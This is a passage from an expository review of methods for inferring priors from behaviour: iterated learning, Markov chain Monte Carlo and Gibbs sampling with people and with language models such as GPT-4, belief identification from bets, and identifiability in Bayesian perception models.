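| Two features | 6 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| One feature with an exception | 56 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Any two members share exactly one feature | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Someone with no preference among the 70 species would give the one-feature rules a total probability of 0.09. The results of the two experiments agree closely, although people saw different amounts of evidence in each. The chains also changed at the speeds the theory predicts. With two examples, the answers changed little after the third round, whereas with three examples they were still shifting after the tenth.

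The researchers estimated these priors by fitting a Bayesian model to all the choices, not by counting the last answers in each chain. The model's predictions for each round correlated with the observed frequencies at 0.99 or better, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the prior was estimated from the same choices. The researchers also excluded participants whom the model classified as answering at random (48 of 117 in the first experiment and 9 of 73 in the second). Better evidence is that the estimated priors agree with research going back to 1961 on how hard people find such categories to learn, which ranks one-feature rules as easiest and two-feature rules next.

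The two intricate species are an exception to that agreement. They are the hardest to learn in the older studies, yet each has about eight times the recovered prior of a typical rule with an exception. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the older tasks required people to memorise the examples, whereas their own participants had everything on screen and could notice the symmetry. If so, the prior depends on both the person and the task. Griffiths and Kalish had similarly warned that the prior in their model covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limits on memory.

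Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2008) ran a later series of experiments with the same category structures and again concluded that iterated learning can reveal people's biases (*Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method for identifying inductive biases*).

### Proportions

Iteration can also reveal a bias that is almost invisible in a single answer. Suppose an invented language has a grammatical rule that some sentences follow and others break. A learner hears ten sentences, estimates the proportion θ that follow the rule, and produces ten of her own for the next learner. Researchers usually describe her prior with a Beta distribution:

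P(θ) ∝ θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b act like counts of rule-following and rule-breaking sentences she has already heard. If she then hears ten sentences, x of which follow the rule, she will on average follow it in a proportion (a + x) / (a + b + 10) of her own sentences.

If a and b are both 0.1, she expects a rule to apply nearly always or nearly never. If five of the ten sentences she learns from follow the rule, her own sentences barely reflect this expectation. On average, five of her ten follow the rule, and there is only a 2 per cent chance that all of them follow it or all of them break it. But in a long chain of such learners, 77 per cent of the sets of ten either all follow the rule or all break it.

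This may explain why real languages contain little unpredictable variation even though adults who learn an invented language seem to reproduce its irregularities quite faithfully. Navarro and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Reali and Griffiths, in which weak biases towards regularity grew as learners passed a language on. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, also find that weak biases can have strong effects after repeated transmission, but they warn that the relationship between learners' biases and the structure of languages is not straightforward. One difficulty is that learners whose prior favours regularity much less strongly than in this example could produce the same regular outcome if they choose the most probable hypothesis.

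### Everyday quantities

For functions and categories, researchers could compare the recovered prior only with how easily people learn them. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's earlier questions about films, poems and pharaohs allow a stricter test, because the true distributions are known. Researchers can also use these questions to test the objection that accurate predictions come only from averaging over a crowd.

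Lewandowsky and colleagues put eight of the questions to 35 people in Australia and the United States. Each person answered every question 20 times, in 160 randomly ordered trials. The first number shown for each question was one of the five from the original survey. After that, the computer picked each new number at random between zero and the person's last answer to the same question. If someone said that a man of 39 would live to 80, the next man could be any age up to 80. This random choice matches the likelihood in the Bayesian model, so if a person answers by sampling from her posterior, her answers should eventually be distributed like her prior.

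MinK, the rival model in which people remember only a couple of examples and report the smallest one that fits, predicts instead that most chains soon become constant. Suppose a woman remembers deaths at 70 and 89. Once she hears an age of 70 or below, she answers "70". The next age cannot then be above 70, so she keeps giving the same answer. In simulations with two memories per person, at least 94 per cent of the chains for most quantities had become constant after ten trials. For films the figure was 77 per cent.

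People's answers generally rose with the numbers they heard, rather than staying constant. The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's last ten answers to a question, plotted against the numbers that person had heard. A constant answer would give a slope of zero. The average slope was clearly above zero for all six quantities they analysed (they left out marriages and waiting times). For film takings, only one of the 35 people had a slope of zero or less. Such slopes were more common for life spans (9 people) and film running times (16 people), but the Bayesian model also predicts nearly constant answers for these quantities over much of the range.

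Within four trials, the starting number also no longer had a detectable effect on the answers. The researchers then pooled everyone's last ten answers and compared them with those that Bayesian samplers using the true distributions would have given to the same questions. The two sets matched well for most quantities, and the average error was about a third of MinK's, although MinK did slightly better for poems and life spans. Fatigue cannot easily explain the result, since tired people would probably drift towards the same kind of answer on every question, whereas these chains settled into distributions of quite different shapes.

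These results count against MinK, but they do not establish that each person knows the whole distribution. Ten late answers are too few to show its shape, and the close matches come from pooled data. The individual results for films also seem to fit a power law somewhat poorly, since the average slope was 0.86, whereas someone who reports the median would predict 1.5 times the takings so far.

The experiment gives some evidence about the response rule, which the original survey could not. If someone knew the true distribution of pharaohs' reigns and always reported the median of her posterior, her chain would make her prior look too low and too narrow. She would add 6.5 years to whatever number she heard, and that number would on average be half her last answer. Her long-run average A would therefore satisfy A = A/2 + 6.5, which gives 13 years, compared with nearly 19 in her prior. She would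 also never give an answer below 6.5 years, though about 15 per cent of the reigns in her prior are shorter than that.

Because the pooled answers resembled the true distributions, Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people behave as if they use the right prior and sample from the posterior. They add that they could not observe the prior or the sampling separately. A different prior combined with a different response rule might have produced the same answers.

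### Mixed populations

When a chain passes from person to person, its outcome depends on whether they share a prior. Navarro and colleagues show that a mixed group generally does not settle at the average of its members' priors.

In one of their simulations, half the learners of an invented language have a Beta prior with a = 2 and b = 1, so they expect 67 per cent of sentences to follow a certain rule. The other half have a = 1 and b = 10 and expect 9 per cent. The average of the two is 38 per cent, but the chain settles at 27. The reason is that the second group's prior counts for as much as 11 earlier sentences and the first group's for only 3. If m is the long-run proportion of sentences that follow the rule, and each learner hears ten, then

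m = ½ × (2 + 10m)/13 + ½ × (1 + 10m)/21

which gives m = 0.27. Learners with the weaker prior follow the rule in 36 per cent of their own sentences, far below the 67 per cent they expected at the start. Those with the stronger prior move only from 9 per cent to 17.5. So the chain misrepresents both groups, but it misrepresents the open-minded one much more.

A small minority with a strong preference can have a large effect on the language. In another simulation, 95 per cent of the learners had no preference and 5 per cent strongly favoured the rule (a = 100, b = 1). On average, the learners' priors predicted that about 52 per cent of sentences would follow the rule, but after 100 generations almost 80 per cent did. When the learners were maximisers, nearly all sentences followed it.

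Such distortions are hard to correct because they depend on who holds which view. If people with extreme views are equally confident on both sides, the average answer hardly changes, though the answers cluster more than the priors do. When Navarro and colleagues simulated people sorting objects into categories, mixing different learners barely changed how coherent the categories were but almost erased the learners' differing preferences about category size. A researcher who saw only the final answers could not tell which of these effects had occurred.

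Navarro and colleagues also tested the effect with people. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked 196 Americans and 124 students in Sydney who would be prime minister afterwards. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired prime ministers, Australia's John Howard and Britain's Gordon Brown. Each participant first read a recommendation from a friend who follows Australian politics closely but has had a few drinks. The Americans took the friend's advice 60 per cent of the time, while the Australians mostly chose Turnbull whatever the friend said. The researchers then simulated chains from the recorded answers, using each answer as the advice for the next person.

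Turnbull was the most common answer even in chains where only 10 to 20 per cent of the people were Australian. In chains that were 90 per cent Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent in an all-American chain. The Australians changed their answers much less.

The most common answer in the all-American chain was Brown, with 42 per cent, but Brown got only 23 per cent when the researchers asked a separate group of Americans for probabilities directly. Some Americans presumably knew more than others, so even an all-American group was mixed. The chain also passed each answer on unchanged as if it were expert advice, the same mismatch that misled the jurors. The experiment therefore shows that confident people dominate a chain, but it cannot show how much of the total error comes from mixing.

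Navarro and colleagues doubt that iterated learning can reveal individual biases unless researchers have some other way to check that participants share the same beliefs. Their argument applies to the families in the function-learning experiment, where each student learned from another student's answers. It applies much less to the experiments on amoebae and everyday quantities, where each chain stayed within one person and participants could not influence one another. Pooling their late answers therefore gives an ordinary average of their separate distributions. However, a person in such a chain may remember her last answer and repeat it, and then her answer no longer depends only on the evidence in front of her. Lewandowsky and colleagues mixed eight questions together, which makes remembering harder but does not rule it out.

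## Sampling from a mental distribution through repeated choices

In iterated learning, people state a hypothesis, such as a total or a rule, and a computer generates new data from it. People can't state what cats look like in that way, but they can say which of two drawings looks more like a cat. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths showed how to turn a long run of such choices into samples from the distribution of appearances that a person associates with a word.

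Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that draw samples from a distribution by moving from one item to another. Statisticians use it when they can calculate how much more probable one item is than another, but not the probability of either. In the version with people, a person makes this comparison.

### The Barker rule

On each trial, the person sees the current item and a new one, which is usually a random variation on it. The item she chooses becomes the current item on the next trial. If p(x) is the probability of item x under her idea of the category, the chain produces samples from p as long as she chooses the new item with probability

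p(new) / (p(new) + p(old))

Statisticians call this the Barker rule. Psychologists call the same formula the Luce choice rule, and in many experiments it describes choices between two options fairly well.

The proof uses a condition called detailed balance. If the current items already follow p, they will go on following it provided that, for every pair of items x and y, moves from x to y are as common as moves from y to x. Suppose the computer is as likely to propose y when the current item is x as the reverse, and call that probability q. Moves from x to y then occur with probability

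p(x) × q × p(y) / (p(x) + p(y))

Swapping x and y leaves this unchanged, so the moves balance.

Suppose that someone's idea of a lemon covers three colours: bright yellow with probability 1/2, pale yellow with 1/3 and green with 1/6. Imagine 720 copies of her partway through the task, with 360 on bright yellow, 240 on pale yellow and 120 on green. The computer proposes each of the other two colours half of the time. So 180 of the copies on bright yellow see pale yellow and choose it with probability 2/5, which means 72 switch. Meanwhile, 120 of the copies on pale yellow see bright yellow and choose it with probability 3/5, so 72 switch the other way. Similarly, 45 switch in each direction between bright yellow and green, and 40 between pale yellow and green, so the total on each colour stays the same. If all 720 had started on green, 49 per cent would be on bright yellow after three trials,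 34 per cent on pale yellow and 17 per cent on green.

### If people choose differently

Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should always choose the more probable item instead of following the Barker rule. The next table shows where the lemon chain settles for her and for some other people with the same idea of a lemon.

| How she chooses | Bright yellow | Pale yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
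| Barker rule | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Barker rule with p squared | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Always the more probable colour | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Barker rule, but keeps the old colour regardless on half of the trials | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Barker rule, but takes the new colour regardless on half of the trials | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The maximiser's chain climbs to a peak of the distribution and stays there. If the distribution has several peaks and the proposed changes are small, the chain may get stuck on a lower one.

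Sanborn and Griffiths also allow for people between these extremes, who choose the new item with probability p(new)^γ / (p(new)^γ + p(old)^γ). The proof still holds with p^γ in place of p, so the chain settles at p^γ, rescaled to add up to 1. The peaks and the ranking of the items stay the same, but the spread changes. For a bell curve, a γ of 4 halves the standard deviation. We can't infer γ from the choices alone, because someone with a narrower distribution who followed the Barker rule exactly would make the same choices.

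The choices can show whether any p fits them. In the example, the odds of choosing bright yellow over pale yellow are 3:2, and the odds of choosing pale yellow over green are 2:1. If some p fits, the odds of choosing bright yellow over green must be 3:1, the product of the other two. A different γ would change the odds, but they would still multiply in this way.

Sanborn and Griffiths give a reason to expect the Barker rule. They tell people that one of the two items comes from the category and the other from elsewhere. If a person thinks both items are equally probable elsewhere, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of p(new) / (p(new) + p(old)) that the new item is the one from the category. A person who chooses by sampling from the posterior will pick the new item with that probability. If she thinks the items' probabilities elsewhere, g(x), differ, the chain settles at a distribution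 proportional to p(x)/g(x). For example, someone who assumes the other fruit is a lime will choose green less often than her idea of a lemon implies.

### Fish, animals and fruit

One test of the method is to teach people a category and see whether their choices recover it. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, taught 36 people to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by their height on a screen. The heights of the farmed fish followed a bell curve with a mean of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm, while the ocean fish were equally likely to have any height from 2.63 to 5.75 cm. Between blocks of training, participants saw two fish and chose which came from the farm, which was the better example of a farmed fish, or which was more likely to have come from the farm. Each person completed three chains of 80 trials,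 starting from a small, a medium and a large fish, and the researchers discarded the first 20 trials of each. For all three questions, the mean and standard deviation of the remaining samples did not differ significantly from those of the farmed fish.

In a second experiment, four groups learned different bell curves. The chains recovered the means well, but the standard deviations tended to be too large. Sanborn and colleagues suggest this happened because people saw the heights imprecisely or had a γ below 1. They excluded eight of the 50 participants because their chains never crossed, so the results show only that the method works for people whose chains converge.

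As a further check, the researchers used the samples to predict how the same people would classify single fish. The predictions were right 69 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 75 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The researchers then studied categories people already had. Eight people made 999 choices each about giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, using stick figures with nine adjustable features, such as neck length. These categories had no known distribution to check against, so the researchers compared the results with those of a more common method, in which the same people classified 1,000 random figures. For each animal, they averaged the figures that people had given that label. Another 80 people then chose between these averages and the averages from the chains. The chains' averages received 99 per cent of the votes for giraffes, 73 per cent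 for horses and 69 per cent for dogs, but only 25 per cent for cats.

Classification answers can't establish what the average member of a category looks like, even in principle. Suppose two categories are bell curves with a variance of 1, centred 1 cm either side of a boundary, and someone samples her answers from the posterior. She would classify every item with exactly the same probabilities if the centres were each 4 cm from the boundary and the variances were 4.

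The chains did much worse at predicting classifications of the animals. They were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. One possible reason is that the random figures came from a narrow range that contained only 0.4 per cent of the chains' samples.

An experiment with apples, oranges and grapes showed that chains can have trouble moving between separate parts of a category. Apples may be red or green but are seldom anything in between, so a chain that moves in small steps rarely gets from one colour to the other. The researchers added occasional large jumps, but people rejected at least 85 per cent of the proposals and the chains did not explore the categories fully. The samples formed separate clusters, which could mean either that the categories have several peaks or that the chains got stuck in different parts of a single peak.

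In *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019) extended the method to discrete items such as images and words, which have no continuous scale of features to vary.

### Gibbs Sampling with People

A choice between two items provides at most one bit of information, and the researcher must also guess a suitable size for the proposed changes. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, replaced the choice with a slider. One person sees a colour and the word "lavender" and adjusts the hue until the colour best matches the word. The next person starts with the resulting colour and adjusts its saturation, another adjusts its lightness, and the cycle repeats. If each setting is a random draw from the distribution of that dimension given the other two, the procedure is a Gibbs sampler,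 like a chain of learners in iterated learning.

People try to find the best match rather than draw at random, so Harrison and colleagues assume that each slider position i has a utility uᵢ (how well it fits the word). They also assume that people perceive these utilities with random errors and pick the position that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing position i is proportional to exp(γuᵢ), as in the formula for a language model's temperature. Here γ takes the place of 1/τ and is larger when the errors are smaller. If the utility is the logarithm of p, the chain settles at p^γ, as it does with choices. The spread of the samples therefore depends partly on how noisy people's answers are.

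The researchers compared the two methods on the colours of eight words, using chains of 30 steps with a different person at each step. Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider chains reached good colours sooner and received clearly higher ratings. The choice method still did worse when the researchers reworded the question, varied the size of the proposed changes, or accounted for the extra time that sliders take.

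Such ratings favour a method that returns only the most typical colours over one that samples faithfully from a broad distribution. To check this, Harrison and colleagues collected ratings of 4,000 random colours and found that the choice chains were more spread out and also had extra peaks in the wrong places, such as blue for "lemon" and red for "grass".

In another version, the researchers averaged ten people's settings at each step before passing the colour on. This raised the ratings further, but it also made the chain behave less like a sampler and more like a search for the best colour. If the settings follow a bell curve, averaging ten of them cuts the standard deviation to about a third, which is equivalent to multiplying γ by ten. Averages can also be misleading when people disagree. For example, if half of them set an apple's hue to red and half to green, the average is yellow.

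The slider method also worked with more complex stimuli. Participants adjusted seven features of a recorded sentence to make it sound angry, happy or sad, and the sad versions were slow, with a narrow pitch range. When people made three-note chords as pleasant as possible, their settings clustered at the intervals of Western music, including the major triad. Others adjusted ten features of computer-generated faces to convey traits such as trustworthiness, seriousness or intelligence. The image generator was trained on a biased collection of photographs, which may help explain why so many of the faces were white. A recovered distribution therefore reflects the available stimuli as well as the participants.

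### GPT-4's colours

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, tried both methods on GPT-4, along with direct prompting and direct sampling. They used six of Harrison and colleagues' eight words and represented each colour only as three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness. GPT-4 chose between two colours in the first method and filled in one missing number in a version of the slider task. In direct prompting, it produced all three numbers for a word such as "strawberry". In direct sampling, it answered yes or no to whether a randomly chosen colour matched the word.

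The temperature was 1, and each chain had 500 steps. The fill-in chains typically converged within 10 steps. The choice chains were the slowest to converge, as they had been with people. Convergence does not show that GPT-4 follows the Barker rule, since a maximiser's chains would also converge if there were only one peak.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the results with the human colours from the averaged slider chains. They divided the colour space into 1,800 bins and calculated the Hellinger distance H, which they define by

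H² = ½ Σᵢ (√aᵢ − √bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the proportions of human and GPT-4 colours in bin i. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no bin in common.

| Word | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Choice | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
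| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

All 24 distances lie between 0.80 and 1. Two distributions, each spread evenly over ten bins, would be 0.95 apart if they shared only one bin. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the choice and fill-in methods are significantly better than the other two at recovering human-like colours. In the table, the choice method has a modest lead, but the fill-in method is hardly better than direct prompting. The distance between the most common human and GPT-4 colours shows a similar pattern, averaging 4.8 for the choice method, 5.0 for the simple yes-or-no questions and 6.6 for the fill-in method.

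But the distances probably exaggerate the disagreement, for two reasons. First, the human chains contain only about 150 colours per word. If 150 human colours and 500 GPT-4 colours came from the same distribution, spread evenly over 200 bins, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.6. Second, each human colour was the average of ten settings, whereas each GPT-4 colour was a single answer. Averages vary less than single answers, so even if GPT-4 answered exactly like an individual person, with a bell curve in each of the three dimensions, the distance would be about 0.75.

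A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will also score close to 1, even if that answer is a good colour. Such repetition may be common. In *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024), several language models matched words to 17 colours, and their answers were generally more concentrated than people's.

A distance of 0.8 might therefore be compatible with fairly close agreement. But all four methods gave distances of 0.95 or more for lemon and grass, which are hard to explain in this way unless GPT-4's answers were very concentrated. The choice method came closest to the human data, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's distributions resembled people's. Comparing two groups of people in the same way would have shown how large a distance to expect between similar minds.

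### Newer models

In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) applied the approach to four newer models that can process images: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. They first checked their procedure on colours, then used generated pictures with ten adjustable features. The model saw two pictures that differed in one feature and chose the one that better fitted a description, such as "trustworthy" for a face or "sittable" for an object. The researchers had considered using a slider instead, but the models tended to move it back and forth, push it to the ends of the scale or make tiny adjustments. Every model completed ten chains of 2,000 trials for each of 23 descriptions. According to Cherep and colleagues, the chains revealed biases that do not appear when researchers ask the models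 directly.

Changing one feature at a time creates a further difficulty, because a model's answers about different features may not fit any single distribution. Suppose a model matches a fruit's size to its ripeness 90 per cent of the time when asked to choose the size, but ignores the size when asked to choose the ripeness, picking either value half of the time. If a researcher alternates the two questions, size and ripeness will match in 90 per cent of the samples recorded after the size question and 50 per cent of those recorded after the ripeness question. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, point out that if the feature to change is picked at random each time, the chain of samples still settles into one distribution, though it is a compromise among the model's inconsistent answers. Changing the features in a fixed order may lead to a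 different compromise.

Choi and colleagues also propose adapting the method to a maximiser, using bets like Ramsey's. The researcher picks a random price between $0 and $100 and asks whether the model would pay that price for a bet that returns $100 if the new value is more plausible than the old one. A model that puts the probability at 0.6 should accept any price below $60, and so accept the new value 60 per cent of the time, even though it always gives the same answer at the same price. In practice, a small Llama model seemed to accept bets at random, and a larger model that reasoned step by step only partly solved the problem.

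### Typical members and priors

All the experiments on categories sample from the probability of each appearance given the category, such as P(colour | lemon). Whether this is a prior depends on what the person is trying to find out. If she sees something yellow and wonders what it is, her hypotheses are "lemon", "banana" and so on. P(yellow | lemon) is then a likelihood, and the chain doesn't measure her prior probability that the object is a lemon. If she knows that the object is a lemon but sees it in poor light, her hypotheses are the colours it might be, and P(colour | lemon) is her prior.

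The wording of the question can matter too, because the best example of a lemon may be yellower than most lemons a person expects to find in a shop. Wording made no difference with the farmed fish, but the participants had only just learned that category and had no ideal fish in mind.

Samples of pleasant chords and attractive faces describe preferences rather than expectations, although Cherep and colleagues call all their distributions priors. The term would be right for "trustworthy" if a model, told that a stranger is trustworthy, expected the kind of face it chose in the experiment. Choosing the more trustworthy-looking of two faces does not show that it would.

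## When behaviour fixes the prior and when it does not

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, assuming the model is right. If it is not identifiable, more of the same data won't determine its value. In the marble game, for example, maximisers with any prior between 0.5 and 0.9 name the colour they see, so a researcher could watch a million of them and still not know which of those priors they held.

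### Bets on the weather

Bets can leave a belief unidentified in the same way. Suppose an ice-cream seller thinks that rain tomorrow has a probability of 1/2. She earns little on wet days, so an extra pound is worth twice as much to her if it rains. If she pays c pounds for a ticket that pays £1 in the event of rain, she gains 1 − c if it rains and loses c if it stays dry. The most she will pay is the price at which the two balance:

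½ × 2 × (1 − c) = ½ × c

This gives c = 2/3, or about 67 pence, so a researcher who infers beliefs from betting prices would conclude that she gives rain a probability of 2/3. Someone who really believes that, and values money equally in all weathers, would also pay 67 pence. The two will agree about every other bet on the weather, because a choice between bets depends only on each probability multiplied by the value of money in that weather, and these products are in the ratio 2 to 1 for both people.

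Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that if we replace a person's probabilities with any others, provided none is zero, and multiply the utility in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, every choice between bets stays the same. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 published the best-known axioms for deriving probabilities from choices, wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Most researchers who measure beliefs still assume that money is worth the same in every state.

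Paying people for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Under the quadratic penalties described earlier, the seller minds the penalty twice as much if it rains, so she does best by reporting a 2/3 chance of rain. A researcher can instead test whether any utility function would make her stated probabilities consistent with her choices, but this does not recover a prior.

The researcher can predict her other bets on the weather without resolving this ambiguity. He does need to resolve it to predict whether she will cancel a picnic, because that depends on how likely she thinks rain is, not on how much a pound is worth to her when it rains.

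The remedies that Tsakas reviews include a 1990 proposal by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane to have people compare a lottery in one state with a lottery in another. For instance, the seller might say whether she would rather have £10 on a wet day or £15 on a dry one. But nobody can let her choose the weather, so her answer is hypothetical.

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a related matter in which the person has no stake. A man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is. He joins a drug trial in which half of the patients receive a placebo. The researcher asks her for the probability that he got the drug if he turns out to recover, and for the same probability if he stays paralysed. Once she knows his condition, she has no reason to care which treatment he had, so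 paying her for accuracy works as intended. Suppose she says 0.8 and 0.4. If q is her overall probability that he recovers, the two answers must average out to the known 0.5:

0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5

So q is 0.25. The probability that he has the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability that he has the placebo, gives 0.10, which is how likely she thought he was to recover before anyone mentioned the drug.

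In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. Tsakas's method does not refute this, because choices can't confirm its assumptions that the wife accepts the 50 per cent figure, believes that a placebo changes nothing, and is indifferent to the treatment once she knows the outcome. But these assumptions are much easier to accept than the assumption that she has no stake in her husband's recovery.

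### Judging lengths and angles

In perception experiments, the loss function causes the trouble that the value of money causes with bets. Researchers model a person who judges the length of a line, say, in four steps:

1. The experimenter shows her a line.
2. Her senses produce a noisy measurement of its length.
3. She combines her prior over lengths with the likelihood of that measurement.
4. She reports the length with the lowest expected loss.

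The researcher sees only the line and the report. In the simplest version, which Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023) set out in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, the prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The person then reports a weighted average of the measurement m and the prior mean:

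report = w × m + (1 − w) × μ, where w = s² / (s² + σ²)

Suppose her reports average 0.8 times the true length plus 2 cm, and her reports of any one line have a standard deviation of 0.8 cm. Then w is 0.8, μ is 2 / 0.2 = 10 cm, and σ is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 cm. Solving the second formula gives s = 2 cm, so the data fix the whole prior. The mean, median and mode of a bell curve coincide, so the result is the same whichever one she reports.

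This calculation assumes that the prior is a bell curve and that she knows how noisy her senses are. If she thought her noise had a standard deviation of 2 cm, the same reports would imply that s is 4 cm.

### One level of noise

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, asked what reports reveal if the prior can have any smooth shape and the senses are more precise for some stimuli than for others. The precision with which the senses register a stimulus θ is written J(θ) and is known as Fisher information. When the noise is small, its variance in the units of the stimulus is 1/J, so quadrupling J halves the standard deviation. The loss is the size of the error raised to a power p, so a larger p penalizes large errors more heavily. The best report is the posterior median if p is 1 and the posterior mean if p is 2.

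J is the easiest component to recover. The researcher takes two bars whose tilts differ by a small angle h and finds the probability R(h) that the person reports the greater tilt for the bar that really is more tilted. Then

√J = √(4π) × the slope of R at h = 0

If R rises from 0.5 by 0.14 per degree, √J is about 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 2 degrees. The researcher doesn't need to know the prior or the loss function for this. Both affect which report goes with each measurement, but a larger measurement always leads to a larger report, so neither affects the order of the two reports.

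If the researcher knows p, the prior follows from the bias, which is the average report minus the true value. For squared error and small noise,

bias = (1/J) × (log P)′ + (1/J)′

where P is the prior and the prime means the slope as θ increases. The first term pulls reports towards values the person considers more probable. The second pushes them towards values that her senses register less precisely, because the posterior has a longer tail on that side and the mean is sensitive to the tail. The researcher has measured J and the bias, so the equation gives the slope of log P everywhere, and from that the prior itself.

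If p is unknown, this no longer works. For other exponents, the second term is multiplied by (p + 2)/4, since a person who minds large errors more will shift her report further towards the long tail. A researcher who assumes an exponent p₂ when the true one is p₁ can make up the difference with a wrong prior:

P₂(θ) ∝ P₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Suppose a person has a flat prior over the tilt of a bar and minimises squared error. Her J is four times as high for vertical and horizontal bars as for diagonal ones. If a researcher assumes an exponent of 4 instead of 2, the prior he infers is the true prior multiplied by the square root of J. He therefore concludes that she thinks vertical and horizontal bars are twice as probable as diagonal ones, and other assumptions would lead him to other priors.

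| Loss the researcher assumes | Recovered prior at vertical and horizontal, relative to diagonal |
|---|---|
| She reports the mode (p₂ = −1 in the formula) | 0.35 |
| p₂ = 1 | 0.71 |
| p₂ = 2 (correct) | 1 |
| p₂ = 4 | 2 |
| p₂ = 8 | 8 |

When the noise is small, all five fit the reports equally well. From the same data, one researcher could therefore conclude that people expect upright lines, and another that they expect slanted ones. But if J is the same everywhere, the extra factor is a constant and drops out, so the prior is identifiable even though the loss function is not.

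### Several levels of noise

The right and wrong combinations give the same value only for the largest part of the bias, which is proportional to the variance of the noise. The smaller parts grow faster with noise. If the standard deviation doubles, the largest part becomes 4 times as big and the next part 16 times. At a single noise level, the researcher sees only the total, and a slight adjustment to the wrong prior can hide the discrepancy. With a second noise level, the researcher can separate the two parts, and a wrong combination will usually predict the smaller one incorrectly.

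Hahn and colleagues prove that two different levels of small noise are enough to identify J, the prior and p in almost every model. The experimenter can change the noise by showing a picture more briefly or at lower contrast. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the noise changes, but the pattern of J across stimuli should stay the same. In practice, more than two levels are useful. In simulations, going from one level to four often helped more than doubling the number of trials, and even 40,000 trials at one level were not always enough.

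"Almost every" here means that a model with a randomly generated prior and J has zero probability of being an exception. But researchers often use one of the exceptions to model durations and other magnitudes. It combines Weber's law, by which the noise grows in proportion to the stimulus, with a lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The posterior is also a bell curve on that scale. Its mean, median and mode differ when we convert back to milliseconds, but moving the centre of the prior changes the reports in exactly the same way as switching from one of these to another.

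Suppose the prior for a duration has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale of natural logarithms. Someone whose prior has a median of 800 milliseconds and who reports the mean of her posterior will give the same reports, at every level of noise, as someone whose prior has a median of 907 milliseconds and who reports the posterior median, or someone whose prior has a median of 1,164 milliseconds and who reports the posterior mode. A researcher can therefore learn the prior's width but not its centre. Hahn and colleagues suggest first getting people used to a different mix of durations, such as one with two peaks, which would change their prior and take the model out of the exceptional set. They have tried this only in simulations.

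They also reanalysed two published experiments. In one, by de Gardelle and colleagues, people saw tilted stripes for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced the angle. At all five display times, J was higher for vertical and horizontal stripes. J varied with angle in a similar way to people's ability to tell angles apart in another study and to the frequency of each angle in photographs. With 2,000 trials from a single display time, the fits with the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, which Hahn and colleagues consider too little to identify the loss function. With 2,000 trials from two very different display times, the difference could exceed 20 units.

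All 9,936 trials together favoured a high exponent, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior. The flat prior is accurate for this experiment, in which all angles were equally common. The formula implies that a researcher who used one display time and assumed squared error, as many studies do, would have recovered a prior favouring diagonals.

In the other experiment, Remington and colleagues asked people to reproduce time intervals at one level of noise. The best-fitting prior looked lognormal, and every loss function fitted almost equally well. When Hahn and colleagues simulated the same model with four levels of noise, they still couldn't identify the loss function, as the theory predicts.

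### What the theorems assume

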